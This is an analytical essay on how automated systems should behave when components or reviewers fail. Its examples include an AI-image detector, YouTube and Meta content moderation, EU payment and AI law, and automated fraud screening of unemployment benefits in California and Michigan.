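A system made of several models can keep running after some of them fail. Its answers may then be worse than no answer, even though it looks like a reduced service. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, found this in their own system for detecting AI-generated images. Three detectors produced five scores, which another model combined into a probability that AI had made the image. The system marked the scores from any failed detector as missing.

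None of the 2,080 images in the main tests made a detector fail, so Singh and colleagues constructed 14 awkward files. Three could not be read at all, and the system correctly gave no verdict. Two others caused partial failures:

| Image | Scores missing | Remaining estimates that AI made the image | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single pixel | 4 of 5 | 1.9% | 99.85% |
| A strip 4,096 pixels wide and 3 high | 3 of 5 | 28% and 22% | 99.91% |

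In both cases, every working detector rated the image more likely real than fake, yet the combined probability that it was fake was close to 100%. The system warned that some detectors had failed, but a program that read only the probability would have treated a nearly blank image as a confirmed fake.

The combining model gave these answers because its training had never included missing scores. When a score is missing, this type of model follows a default path, and nearly all the default paths here happened to lead towards "AI-generated". When all five scores were missing, the model gave a 99.95 percent probability that the image was AI-generated. When all five were zero, it gave 0.06 percent. With no evidence, a sensible answer would have been close to 50 percent, the share of AI-generated images in the main test set.

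An earlier version of the system used zero to mark a failure. Zero also meant "certainly real", so a failure to read an image counted as strong evidence that the image was genuine. Cloudflare's older proxy also used zero for a failure, but there zero counted as evidence of a bot. Both systems marked failures with a number that was also a valid score, so the meaning of that score determined whether they failed open or closed.

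Adding detectors does not help much if they fail together. Three of the five scores came from versions of one detector that prepared images the same way, so an image that broke one version broke all three. Singh and colleagues had also run random tests in which each score could go missing independently, and these made the system look safer than it was. Even in those tests, removing half the scores reduced accuracy from 98 to 73 percent. Replacing each missing score with that detector's average kept accuracy at 84 percent.

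Singh and colleagues recommend a fixed rule outside the model that requires working scores from at least two different kinds of detector. The system then declines to judge the single pixel. For the strip, they average the two remaining scores, which gives 25 percent and agrees with both detectors. They prefer a fixed rule to training the model on missing scores, because developers can train it only on failures they have already thought of. The evidence is limited to two artificial images and one system, so it does not show how often partial failures mislead real users. It also leaves open what a platform should do with an image that the system declines to judge.

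### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate, override a decision or stop the system in "a safe state". Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require such plans in every case.

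These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from the original dates in August 2026 and August 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

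These rules will not cover many of the systems discussed here. The list includes credit scoring but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. It also leaves out ordinary content moderation and systems that only check whether a person is who they claim to be, such as a face scan at login.

The Act does not settle which state is safe for benefits. If an official stops software that approves new claims and cancels old ones, people already receiving money keep it, while new applicants get nothing until somebody reads their claims. An office could plan to pay new applicants a smaller, provisional amount during the outage. Some of that money would go to people who are not entitled to it, but families with no other income could buy food while they wait.

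## Content moderation with too few reviewers, and which error did more harm

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent their content reviewers home. Their moderation software still worked, but far fewer people were available to check doubtful cases, so each company had to either allow or block more of those posts without human review. The figures they published for that spring are probably the best evidence on which error does more harm in content moderation and which one a platform can undo.

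### YouTube's choice to remove too much

Normally, software flags suspicious videos on YouTube and people decide what to do with them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options for when few reviewers are available. The company could remove only the videos that reviewers had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software remove videos unchecked, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose the second option and gave responsibility as its reason, which does not quite explain the choice, since it also has a responsibility to the people whose videos it removes. In effect, it judged that leaving a harmful video up does more damage than taking a harmless one down, and it lowered its threshold for blocking.

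It went furthest on violent extremism and child safety, where it knowingly accepted lower accuracy. Removals in these areas more than tripled. The child safety rules that the software enforced cover dares and challenges that might endanger minors, as well as abuse.

The table uses figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). The percentages follow from them.

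| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube says that removals more than doubled from the first quarter, which fits the 5.6 million first-quarter removals in TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* better than Tubefilter's 6.1 million. Both figures are a low starting point. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports that YouTube removed almost 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, so the rise over a year was only 27 percent. Some of the rise may also have come from people stuck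 at home making more videos, an explanation that International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* attributes to YouTube.

YouTube tried to limit the harm to people whose videos it removed by mistake. It normally gives a channel a "strike" for breaking the rules and can remove a channel that has several. During the shortage, it gave no strike for a video that no person had reviewed unless it had very high confidence that the video broke the rules. Channel removals stayed at roughly 2 million a quarter while video removals nearly doubled, which suggests that the precaution worked, although YouTube removes channels for other reasons too. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

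YouTube was less careful with comments, or at least published less about them. Tubefilter reports that it removed 2.1 billion comments in the second quarter, up from 694 million in the first. The appeal figures don't measure mistakes in those removals, because they count only appeals against video removals, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

### Facebook removed less where it needed people

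Facebook (now Meta) also relied more on software that spring, but some of its figures rose and others fell. The table shows how many posts it acted on, using numbers from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020) and the data sheet in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

| Kind of post | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | Change |
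|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,400 | −52% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
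| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |

Tubefilter concluded that Facebook had apparently preferred to err by removing too little, the opposite of YouTube. But the company probably didn't choose a direction by comparing harms, because it accepted a fall in action on child exploitation and suicide while more than doubling its action on hate speech. Action on child exploitation fell on Instagram but rose on Facebook, although the harm to the child is the same on both.

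The supply of reviewers and software explains the pattern better. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, by Facebook's vice president of integrity (Rosen, 2020), attributes the falls in suicide and child exploitation cases to the shortage of reviewers. Rosen added on a press call that people could not easily review graphic material at home with their families around them (Facebook, 2020). The software also depended on reviewers' decisions. When a reviewer rejects an image, the software looks for identical or similar copies and removes those too. If an image has 50 such copies and nobody has time to review it, all 51 posts stay online.

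The company had more automation for hate speech. In the first quarter it expanded its software in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved it in English, and in the second it extended automation in English, Spanish and Burmese. The share of hate speech it found before any user reported it rose from 89 to 95 percent. Rosen said these improvements largely drove the increase in removals from 9.6 to 22.5 million. The software would probably have removed more posts even with reviewers present, so the increase does not measure what a platform does when they are away.

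Facebook acted on 5 million suicide and self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019, according to Gizmodo. Most of the drop from 5 million to 911,000 came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March, so something other than the pandemic must have caused much of it.

Facebook did consider harm when deciding which posts its reviewers would see first. Software ranked the waiting posts by severity, and Rosen said the most urgent included live videos and posts in which somebody seemed about to take their own life. The outcome for the rest depended mainly on whether Facebook had software that could act without a reviewer. Where it didn't, Facebook failed open without announcing a decision to do so.

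### Which mistakes the platforms could undo

YouTube restored 161,000 videos, but only after they had been offline for weeks. That delay matters little for a cookery lesson but a great deal for a video about where to get a virus test. Still, most wrongful removals of this kind lost the author some viewers and caused some annoyance, and because YouTube issued no strike, the harm did not spread to the rest of the channel.

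A missed post can do far more harm than a wrongful removal. Removing a post later doesn't undo the harm if a teenager has already hurt himself after seeing it encourage self-harm, or if people have already watched a child being abused. For such material, the argument from irreversible harm favours removing too much, as YouTube did, and Facebook's reduced action on Instagram is more worrying than YouTube's extra removals.

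But blocking posts about suicide can also do harm. A woman who writes that she cannot go on may be asking her friends for help. If software hides her post because it resembles posts that encourage suicide, her friends never see it, and that harm may be permanent too. Neither default is safe for a post like hers, so a platform should send it to its remaining reviewers among the first, as Facebook tried to do.

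Much of what platforms remove is less serious. Spam and misleading videos made up 28 percent of YouTube's removals that quarter, according to MyJoyOnline (2020). It does little harm to leave up one advertisement for fake sunglasses or to remove one video that the software mistakes for spam. For this kind of content, the choice between failing open and failing closed depends on how many mistakes of each kind there are.

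### What the appeal figures can and cannot support

YouTube's reinstatements came to 1.4 percent of its removals. If the company was right to restore those videos, at least about that share of its removals were mistakes. The true share is higher if some people with harmless videos did not appeal or wrongly lost their appeals.

The 50 percent success rate is no better as an estimate of the share of removals that were wrong, because mistakes are probably far more common among appealed removals than among removals in general. A spammer who knows he broke the rules has less reason to appeal than a teacher whose lesson disappears. Applying the rate to all removals would give 5.7 million wrongful removals, which is probably much too high. YouTube rejected about 164,000 appeals. Without further assumptions, the appeals show only that at least 1.4 percent of the removals were wrong and at least 1.4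 percent were right.

The number of videos YouTube wrongly removed depends on what share of the affected uploaders appealed successfully. If one in four did, YouTube wrongly removed about 644,000 videos, or 6 percent of its removals. If only one in 20 did, it wrongly removed about 3.2 million, or 28 percent. YouTube published nothing that would show which estimate is closer.

YouTube's own account suggests that the number was well above 161,000. In a normal quarter, YouTube says, its reviewers find no violation in "millions of videos" that the software has flagged. With most of those reviewers absent, the software would have removed some of these videos. The number removed depends on how confident the software had to be to remove a video by itself, which YouTube did not disclose.

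The appeals are better evidence of change. About 3 percent of removals led to an appeal in both quarters, yet the success rate doubled. Wrongful removals therefore made up a larger share of all removals than before, unless the people appealing had changed or the staff who judged appeals had become more lenient.

Facebook lacks even this evidence, because it could not offer appeals in most cases. People could register disagreement, and its teams looked for patterns in those responses. Gizmodo reports that Facebook restored, without any appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed under its terrorism rules, equal to 6 percent of the quarter's removals in that category. Some may have been removed in an earlier quarter. A platform can evidently find mistakes in bulk without waiting for complaints, but it has to look for them. Saltzer and Schroeder's assumption that a wrongful refusal soon comes to light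 is least likely to hold when a company increases automated removals and suspends appeals at the same time.

### Removals do not measure what people saw

Counts of removed posts are an equally poor measure of missed harm. Removals may fall because a platform missed more harmful posts or because people wrote fewer of them, and they may rise because detection improved or because people wrote more. When a French journalist asked Rosen whether people had posted more hate during lockdown, he attributed the rise to automation but acknowledged that the company did not yet have the figure it most wanted.

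Prevalence is the share of all views that go to posts breaking the rules, so a post that a million people see counts for more than one that nobody sees. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 42 percent of the videos YouTube removed in that quarter had no views. A count of removals doesn't show whether the software stopped those videos just in time or whether they would never have found an audience.

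Facebook had begun publishing prevalence for some kinds of post, but it stopped calculating it for violent and graphic content in the same quarter that it acted on 10 million fewer such posts. For suicide and self-injury, it reported only that less than 0.05 percent of views went to posts that broke the rules, so the published figure would have been the same if the true share had doubled from 0.02 to 0.04 percent.

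Outsiders can check on a small scale whether a platform misses harmful posts. Gizmodo describes an experiment, published in January 2020, in which Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules. Facebook removed about half. The result shows that a full staff of reviewers also left up posts that informed readers considered violations. It does not show how much hate the platform missed overall, because the two researchers picked the posts themselves.

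The evidence from 2020 does not show which company did more harm, because nobody measured the damage in either case. YouTube made more mistakes that it could partly correct, while Facebook probably missed more material that can do lasting damage. Facebook's record is also not a good test of Douek's prediction that platforms would become unusable if they left more up, because the company removed less in some categories and much more in others.

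### Meta's turn towards fewer automated removals

In January 2025, Meta deliberately made its moderation more likely to fail open when its AI was unsure. Its filters would concentrate on illegal and very harmful posts, and for lesser violations the company would usually wait for a user report. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

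Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when the company was removing millions of posts a day. At 3 million removals a day, that would be 300,000 to 600,000 mistakes. Meta switched off filters that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required more than one check before a removal. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75 percent.

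SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, objects that a company makes fewer mistakes if it looks for fewer violations. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 150,000. If it switches off half its filters and the rest have the same error rate, it removes 500,000 posts and is wrong about 75,000. It has halved its wrongful removals, but it now leaves up 425,000 posts that it should have removed.

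EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta's removals fell by up to 50 percent, including for hateful content and bullying. Mistakes in the United States fell by more than that, so Meta's accuracy probably improved, though the two figures cover different places and periods.

The harm appeared mainly in violent and graphic content. Most other categories stayed roughly level, apart from a small rise in bullying on Facebook in early 2025. The next table shows violent and graphic posts' share of Facebook views, with the reasons Meta gave for each change. The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

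| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
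| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Someone who views 500 posts a day would on average have seen one such post every three days at the end of 2024 and one a day by mid-2026. Meta cautions against attributing the whole increase to its new policy, because it also changed how it labels posts during that period, and wars and disasters produce more violent footage. But it attributed the rise in violent content on Facebook from April to June 2025 to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. This is the clearest admission in these reports that protecting authors from moderation mistakes exposed viewers to more harm.

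Prevalence can also miss harm because it measures only content that breaks the rules. Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in the same month that it changed its filters. An insult that was banned in December but allowed in February no longer counts as a violation, whether or not it harms its target. So a steady prevalence figure for hate speech would be weak evidence that people saw no more of it than before.

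### A better measure of wrongful removals

Meta has since published a direct estimate of wrongful removals, which YouTube's appeal figures could not provide. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company has people relabel a sample of the posts it has acted on. "Precision" is the share that broke the rules. Two people may label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. The sample includes posts by people who never appealed.

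According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91 and 92 percent, so roughly one removal in ten or twelve was wrong. At that rate, YouTube would have wrongly removed more than a million videos in the spring of 2020, while it reinstated only 161,000 on appeal. The companies and years differ, so this comparison only illustrates how far appeal counts can understate wrongful removals.

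Meta also points out that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1 percent of all posts on its platforms in that quarter. The company counts "hundreds of billions" of posts, however. If there were 300 billion, 0.1 percent would be 300 million, so the number of wrongful removals could be large even if it was well below that limit.

Precision does not measure the harm a platform misses. A platform that removed only its ten most blatant violations would have a precision of 100 percent. Comparing precision directly with prevalence also doesn't show how much more harm was missed for each gain in accuracy, because precision is a share of removals and prevalence is a share of views.

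### Replacing the reviewers

The shortage of reviewers in 2020 was an emergency, and most of Facebook's reviewers were working again by August. The more recent shortage is deliberate. In 2025, Meta began using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts were harmless. Meta (2026) then announced that it would use more advanced AI wherever this consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes that these companies, including Accenture, supply many of Meta's human moderators.

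By June 2026, language models were handling about half of the requests at Meta that had previously gone to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also reports that AI does half of the review, though the 90 percent in its headline is a share of reviews for some content, not of staff. The Financial Times expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says its models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations.

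If those figures hold in ordinary use, both people who post and people who view posts gain, and the choice between failing open and failing closed matters less because fewer cases are in doubt. But the figures come from Meta's own tests, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that nobody outside has verified them or knows which languages they covered. An overall improvement can hide worse results in some languages. Suppose human reviewers make 80 mistakes on 800 posts in English and 20 on 200 posts in other languages. If a model reviewing the same posts makes 50 and 37, it makes 13 percent fewer mistakes in total but 85 percent more in the other languages.

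Meta employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian in November 2026 described errors of roughly this kind. They said that the AI often misreads context, especially in languages other than English, and takes down posts that should stay up. They also said that Meta had cut some moderation teams by half. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one of them, who found it hard to reach anyone able to correct a mistake, even with contacts inside the company. These are a few insiders' impressions and may reflect anger about the layoffs, but they concern cases that an average would hide.

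Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, has also recorded a rise in complaints about Meta's platforms, from 210 incidents in all of 2025 to 514 in the first half of 2026. The group relies on people to report incidents, so some of the increase may have come from more people knowing about it. Its records do not show that AI caused each removal or that each removal was wrong. Infobae reports that users were known to have appealed in 296 cases across all platforms, and only 98 of those cases had a documented reply.

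Comparing a model with a person also ignores how the two work together. In normal times, YouTube's reviewers corrected the software's mistakes before they affected the author. A model that outperforms a reviewer working alone may still do worse than a model and a reviewer together. A model that misinterprets a slang word also repeats the error on every post that contains it, while a reviewer who misunderstands the word misjudges only the posts she reads.

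Reviewers also help a platform notice faults in its software. Late in 2025, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled wrongful removals. Meta does not explain how it found the bug. A model that wrongly removes posts with high confidence sends none of them to a person for review, so people may first notice the fault when appeals rise or an experienced reviewer thinks the removals look odd. With fewer reviewers and slower appeals, such a fault could last longer.

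### An experiment that would count both errors

No one has published how many views of harmful posts a platform prevents for each harmless post it hides. Sampling removed posts cannot answer this, because nobody knows how many people would have seen them if they had stayed up. A platform could find out by randomly choosing which doubtful posts to hide and which to leave up.

Suppose a platform takes 20,000 posts its model is unsure about, publishes half of them and hides the other half until a reviewer has decided. People then label every post without knowing the model's score or which half the post was in. If 10 percent of each half are harmful and each harmful post gets 300 views before review, publishing leads to 300,000 harmful views. Hiding prevents about as many views but delays 9,000 harmless posts, so the platform would prevent about 33 harmful views for each harmless post it delayed.

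People could still disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile, but they would be disagreeing about values. Many would accept 33 views of a crude insult to spare one author a two-day delay, and fewer would accept 33 views of a beheading. The platform could publish the ratio for each kind of post instead of making general claims to be responsible or to protect free expression.

The platform should exclude from the experiment any posts that may show child abuse or put somebody's life in danger, since nobody should publish those as a test. For these, it could label a random sample of views large enough to estimate how often people see them. If 0.02 percent of views go to posts that encourage suicide, a sample of a million views would contain about 200 such views, and a doubling after a cut in reviewers would be easy to see.

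Both measurements should give separate results for each language and for the people most at risk. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, wants platforms to consider those people whenever they evaluate automated moderation. People should do the labelling, preferably people who do not work for the platform. Meta has begun to use AI to measure prevalence as well as to moderate. If both models misread the same Amharic insult, the post will stay up and the statistics will count it as harmless.

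## Fraud screening in payments and benefits, and who pays for each error

When a payment or benefit goes wrong, the loss is usually money, so it is easier to trace who bore it than with an online post. An institution has reason to weigh wrongful blocks and missed harms fairly if it pays for both. If it pays for only one, it may guard against that error and neglect the other.

### Who loses on a card payment

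Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to buy €100 shoes while the cardholder's bank is offline, and stand-in processing approves the payment. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2, the bank must refund the cardholder for an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Under Article 74, she may have to bear up to €50 of the loss for a lost or stolen card, or all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But if the bank did not require strong customer authentication (two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint), she bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

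The companies then settle the loss among themselves. Card networks generally treat a stand-in approval as the bank's own, so the shop keeps the €100 and the bank loses it. A shop that accepts a card without any approval, perhaps because its terminal is offline, usually bears the loss. If the shop or the company that handles its payments fails to accept strong authentication, Article 74 also requires it to compensate the bank.

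| | Customer | Shop | Bank | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in processing approves a fraudulent payment | Gets a refund, in some cases less €50 | Usually keeps the money | Usually bears the loss | Loses little or nothing |
| The shop's side fails to accept strong authentication, and the payment is fraudulent | Gets a refund | Bears the loss, directly or through its payment company | Refunds the customer and recovers the money | Loses little or nothing |
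| The bank or network declines a legitimate payment | Pays another way or goes without | Loses the sale if she cannot pay another way | Loses a fee and perhaps a customer | Loses a fee |

The law allows exemptions from strong authentication, such as for small payments, but it is less obvious who pays for fraud when both sides choose to use an exemption. The European Banking Authority's *Liability for fraud when SCA exemption used* records a question about this from someone who found the directive unclear.

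The directive lets a fraud victim demand her money back by the next business day, but it gives much less to a customer whose legitimate payment the bank refuses. Under Article 79, the bank must tell the customer about the refusal and, if possible, the reason and how to correct any factual mistake behind it. The directive treats a refused payment as one the bank never received, so a tenant whose rent payment was wrongly refused cannot rely on the rules on late or faulty payments.

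Under the threshold formula, the point at which a payment should be refused depends heavily on who bears the loss. Suppose the bank earns 20 cents on the €100 purchase and would lose the full €100 to fraud. If it counts nothing else, it should refuse any payment with more than about a 0.2 percent chance of being fraudulent. If it also counts €20 for the risk of annoying a good customer, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. Suppose instead that the shop bears the fraud. It makes €30 on a legitimate sale and loses shoes that cost it €70 on a fraudulent one, so it should accept the payment unless the chance of fraud is above 30 percent. At a 20 percent chance of fraud, the bank would refuse the payment and the shop would accept it, even though both are acting sensibly.

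Visa found that banks set cautious stand-in limits, perhaps partly because the bank bears most of the fraud losses while the shop bears most of the lost sales. But a bank would also set tighter limits because it knows less during an outage, so its caution does not prove that liability is the cause.

These rules protect a customer only if she did not authorise the payment. If a caller pretending to be her bank persuades her to send the money herself, she usually bears the loss. The EU plans to change this with a new Payment Services Regulation, which will give customers a right to a refund for this kind of impersonation (PwC Legal, 2026). The regulation will also require banks to monitor payments more closely, and Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that a bank that fails to do so may have to refund the customer. Parliament and the member states agreed on the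 reform in November 2025 but had not formally adopted it by April 2026. It will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the present rules will last until 2028 at the earliest.

### When a bank cannot check the payee's name

A bank transfer goes to an account number, so a customer who types the right name and the wrong number can pay a stranger. Since 9 October 2025, banks have had to offer a check that the name and number belong together (Meußer, Huertas and Siebrecht, *Verification of Payee requirements (VoP) under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*). According to Better Regulation's *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers* (2024), the bank must run the check before the customer can authorise the transfer.

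To check a payee's name, the customer's bank has to ask the payee's bank, which may be offline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) introduced Article 5c, which covers what to tell the customer if the name matches, nearly matches or does not match, but sets no separate default for a missing answer. Under the article, the check must not prevent the customer from authorising the transfer, even if the name is wrong, so it appears to fail open. The bank can warn her that it could not verify the name, and she decides whether to go ahead.

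The article also sets out who bears the loss. A bank that has met its duties is not liable if a customer still sends money to a wrong number. If the money goes astray because the customer's bank failed to run the check, that bank must refund her. If the payee's bank was at fault, it must compensate the customer's bank. An outage would presumably count as a failure to run the check, although a court might have to decide.

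This is a sensible way to fail open, because urgent payments still go through and the bank whose system failed has a reason to repair it. It works less well if the bank can shift the loss back to customers by showing a warning they have learned to ignore. If the check fails on one transfer in five, most people will soon click past the warning. The check also does not help against a thief who gives the victim the real name on his account.

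### How California failed in both directions

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance programme, which replaces part of a worker's lost wages. In California, about 40,000 people normally apply each week. During the first two months of the pandemic, the average was 500,000, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. The Employment Development Department, which runs the programme, sent about 40 percent of applications to staff because its automatic checks could not confirm the applicant's identity. Staff could process about 2,000 a day, but from May to July 2020 they received 24,000 a day. By September, 1.7 million claims were waiting. These applicants waited at least three weeks for their money, and many waited months.

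While the department was failing closed for these people, it was failing open for others. In April 2020, it removed an alert that stopped payment when there were doubts about a claimant's identity. The California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021) found that managers had wrongly believed other safeguards would stop those payments. The department restored the alert in August, after it had made these payments:

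| | Claims | Total paid | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department later confirmed the claimant's identity | 93,000 | $490 million | about $5,300 |
| Department could not confirm it | almost 77,000 | more than $1 billion | about $13,000 |

The department failed open by paying these doubtful claims and checking them later. It confirmed the claimant's identity for about 55 percent of the claims, but about two-thirds of the money went to the others. The suspicious claims were larger mainly because claimants could ask for back pay. One person, whose identity the department never confirmed, applied on 3 August, reported losing work 26 weeks earlier, and received almost $22,000.

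A reduced service would have suited these claims well. If the department had paid at most $2,000 on each claim until it confirmed the claimant's identity, the unconfirmed claims would have cost at most $154 million instead of $1 billion, and the 93,000 legitimate claimants could still have bought food. The department did something similar in September 2020, when it stopped granting back pay automatically. New claims under the main federal programme then fell sharply, though the California State Auditor could not show that the change caused the drop.

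The alert accounted for only a small part of the suspected fraud. From March to December 2020, the department paid $111 billion in benefits, including about $10.4 billion on 597,000 claims it later considered possibly fraudulent. It stopped payment on another 1.6 million suspicious claims, which the auditor estimated would have cost $12.8 billion. By early 2022, the state administration's estimate of suspected fraud had risen to $20 billion.

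About 94 percent of that $20 billion came from a temporary programme for self-employed workers. California decided which of these claims to pay, but the federal government supplied the money, so the state had less to lose by failing open than if it had been spending its own. There are other explanations, however. Self-employed people had no employer who could contradict a false claim. Federal guidance had told states to backdate claims, and the resulting back pay made the programme attractive to thieves.

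### The suspension of 1.1 million claims

In December 2020, the department hired Pondera, an investigation firm, to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million earlier claims. Pondera's software gave each claim a fraud score, and the department stopped payments on 1.1 million of them without warning. The claimants had to prove their identity online or lose their claims permanently. At least 600,000 of the claims, or 55 percent, were legitimate. (Insurance Journal (2021) relayed an early report of 1.4 million suspended claims, but the Legislative Analyst's Office later gave the lower figure.)

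The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) found that these legitimate claimants missed weeks of payments. The other 500,000 claims were not necessarily fraudulent. Some of those people may have found new jobs, and others may have been unable to use the website.

The department could have kept paying for two weeks while it asked people to confirm their identity. This would have given more money to thieves, but 600,000 of the flagged claims were legitimate and at most the 500,000 unconfirmed ones were fraudulent. If each claim was worth $300 a week, two more weeks would have paid up to $300 million to thieves and $360 million on time to legitimate claimants. By the threshold formula, the department should have kept paying if a week's delay to an honest claimant was at least five-sixths as bad as a week's payment to a thief. The delay may well be worse than the payment to a thief when the claimant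 has just lost her job.

The department did not pay for either mistake out of its own budget. Federal taxpayers bore most of the fraud losses, and claimants bore the effects of the suspension. But the department faced public criticism, first for delays and then for fraud, which may explain why it went from one error to the other. In September 2020, a team appointed by the governor criticised "a culture of allowing fear of fraud to trump all other considerations". The team found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review. Three months later, the department carried out the mass suspension.

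In July 2021, the agency changed its default for another kind of doubtful case, claimants waiting for an eligibility interview. The interviews had fallen far behind, so it began paying these claimants while they waited.

### When an unanswered letter counts as fraud

Michigan's automated system, MiDAS, could find people guilty of fraud without any human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed fixed rules. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, lost by default. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the system treated a missing reply or certain multiple-choice answers as grounds for a finding of fraud.

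MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state later re-examined some of them and found that 93 percent of those were wrong. That figure covers only the reviewed cases, though it is sometimes quoted as the system's overall error rate, and the rate among the rest may have been higher or lower. Even if every other case was correct, a system that can be wrong 93 percent of the time on any large group of cases should not accuse people by itself.

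Not replying is weak evidence of guilt because honest people miss letters too. Suppose the system flags 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 are cheating. If 80 of the cheats and 300 of the 900 honest claimants do not reply, only 21 percent of the 380 people who stay silent are cheating. Many of the honest ones may have moved house, or may no longer check their account because they have found work and stopped claiming.

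California's benefits department also counted a state claim as fraudulent if the worker did not confirm her identity when asked. This produced an estimate of $1.3 billion in fraud against the state's regular programme. The Legislative Analyst's Office considers this too high, because many claimants had already used up their benefits and others may have given up after trying to send documents, and it cites another estimate of $100 million. If a department counts everyone who gives up as fraudulent, making its checks harder will increase the amount of fraud it appears to have stopped.

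Michigan could also gain financially from a false accusation. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a state fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. By then the state had repaid $5.4 million to people it had wrongly accused, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. The state therefore had little financial reason to look for mistakes, though this does not show that anyone designed MiDAS to raise money.

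Michigan stopped using automated fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. Claimants sued, and almost seven years after the automated findings had ended, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from the state in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

### A three-day wait for retirement claims

The US Social Security Administration pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits. On 14 April 2025, it introduced software to check telephone claims for fraud. Staff had to hold each claim for up to three business days during the check. The agency said that anyone the software flagged would have to prove their identity in person (Social Security Administration, 2025).

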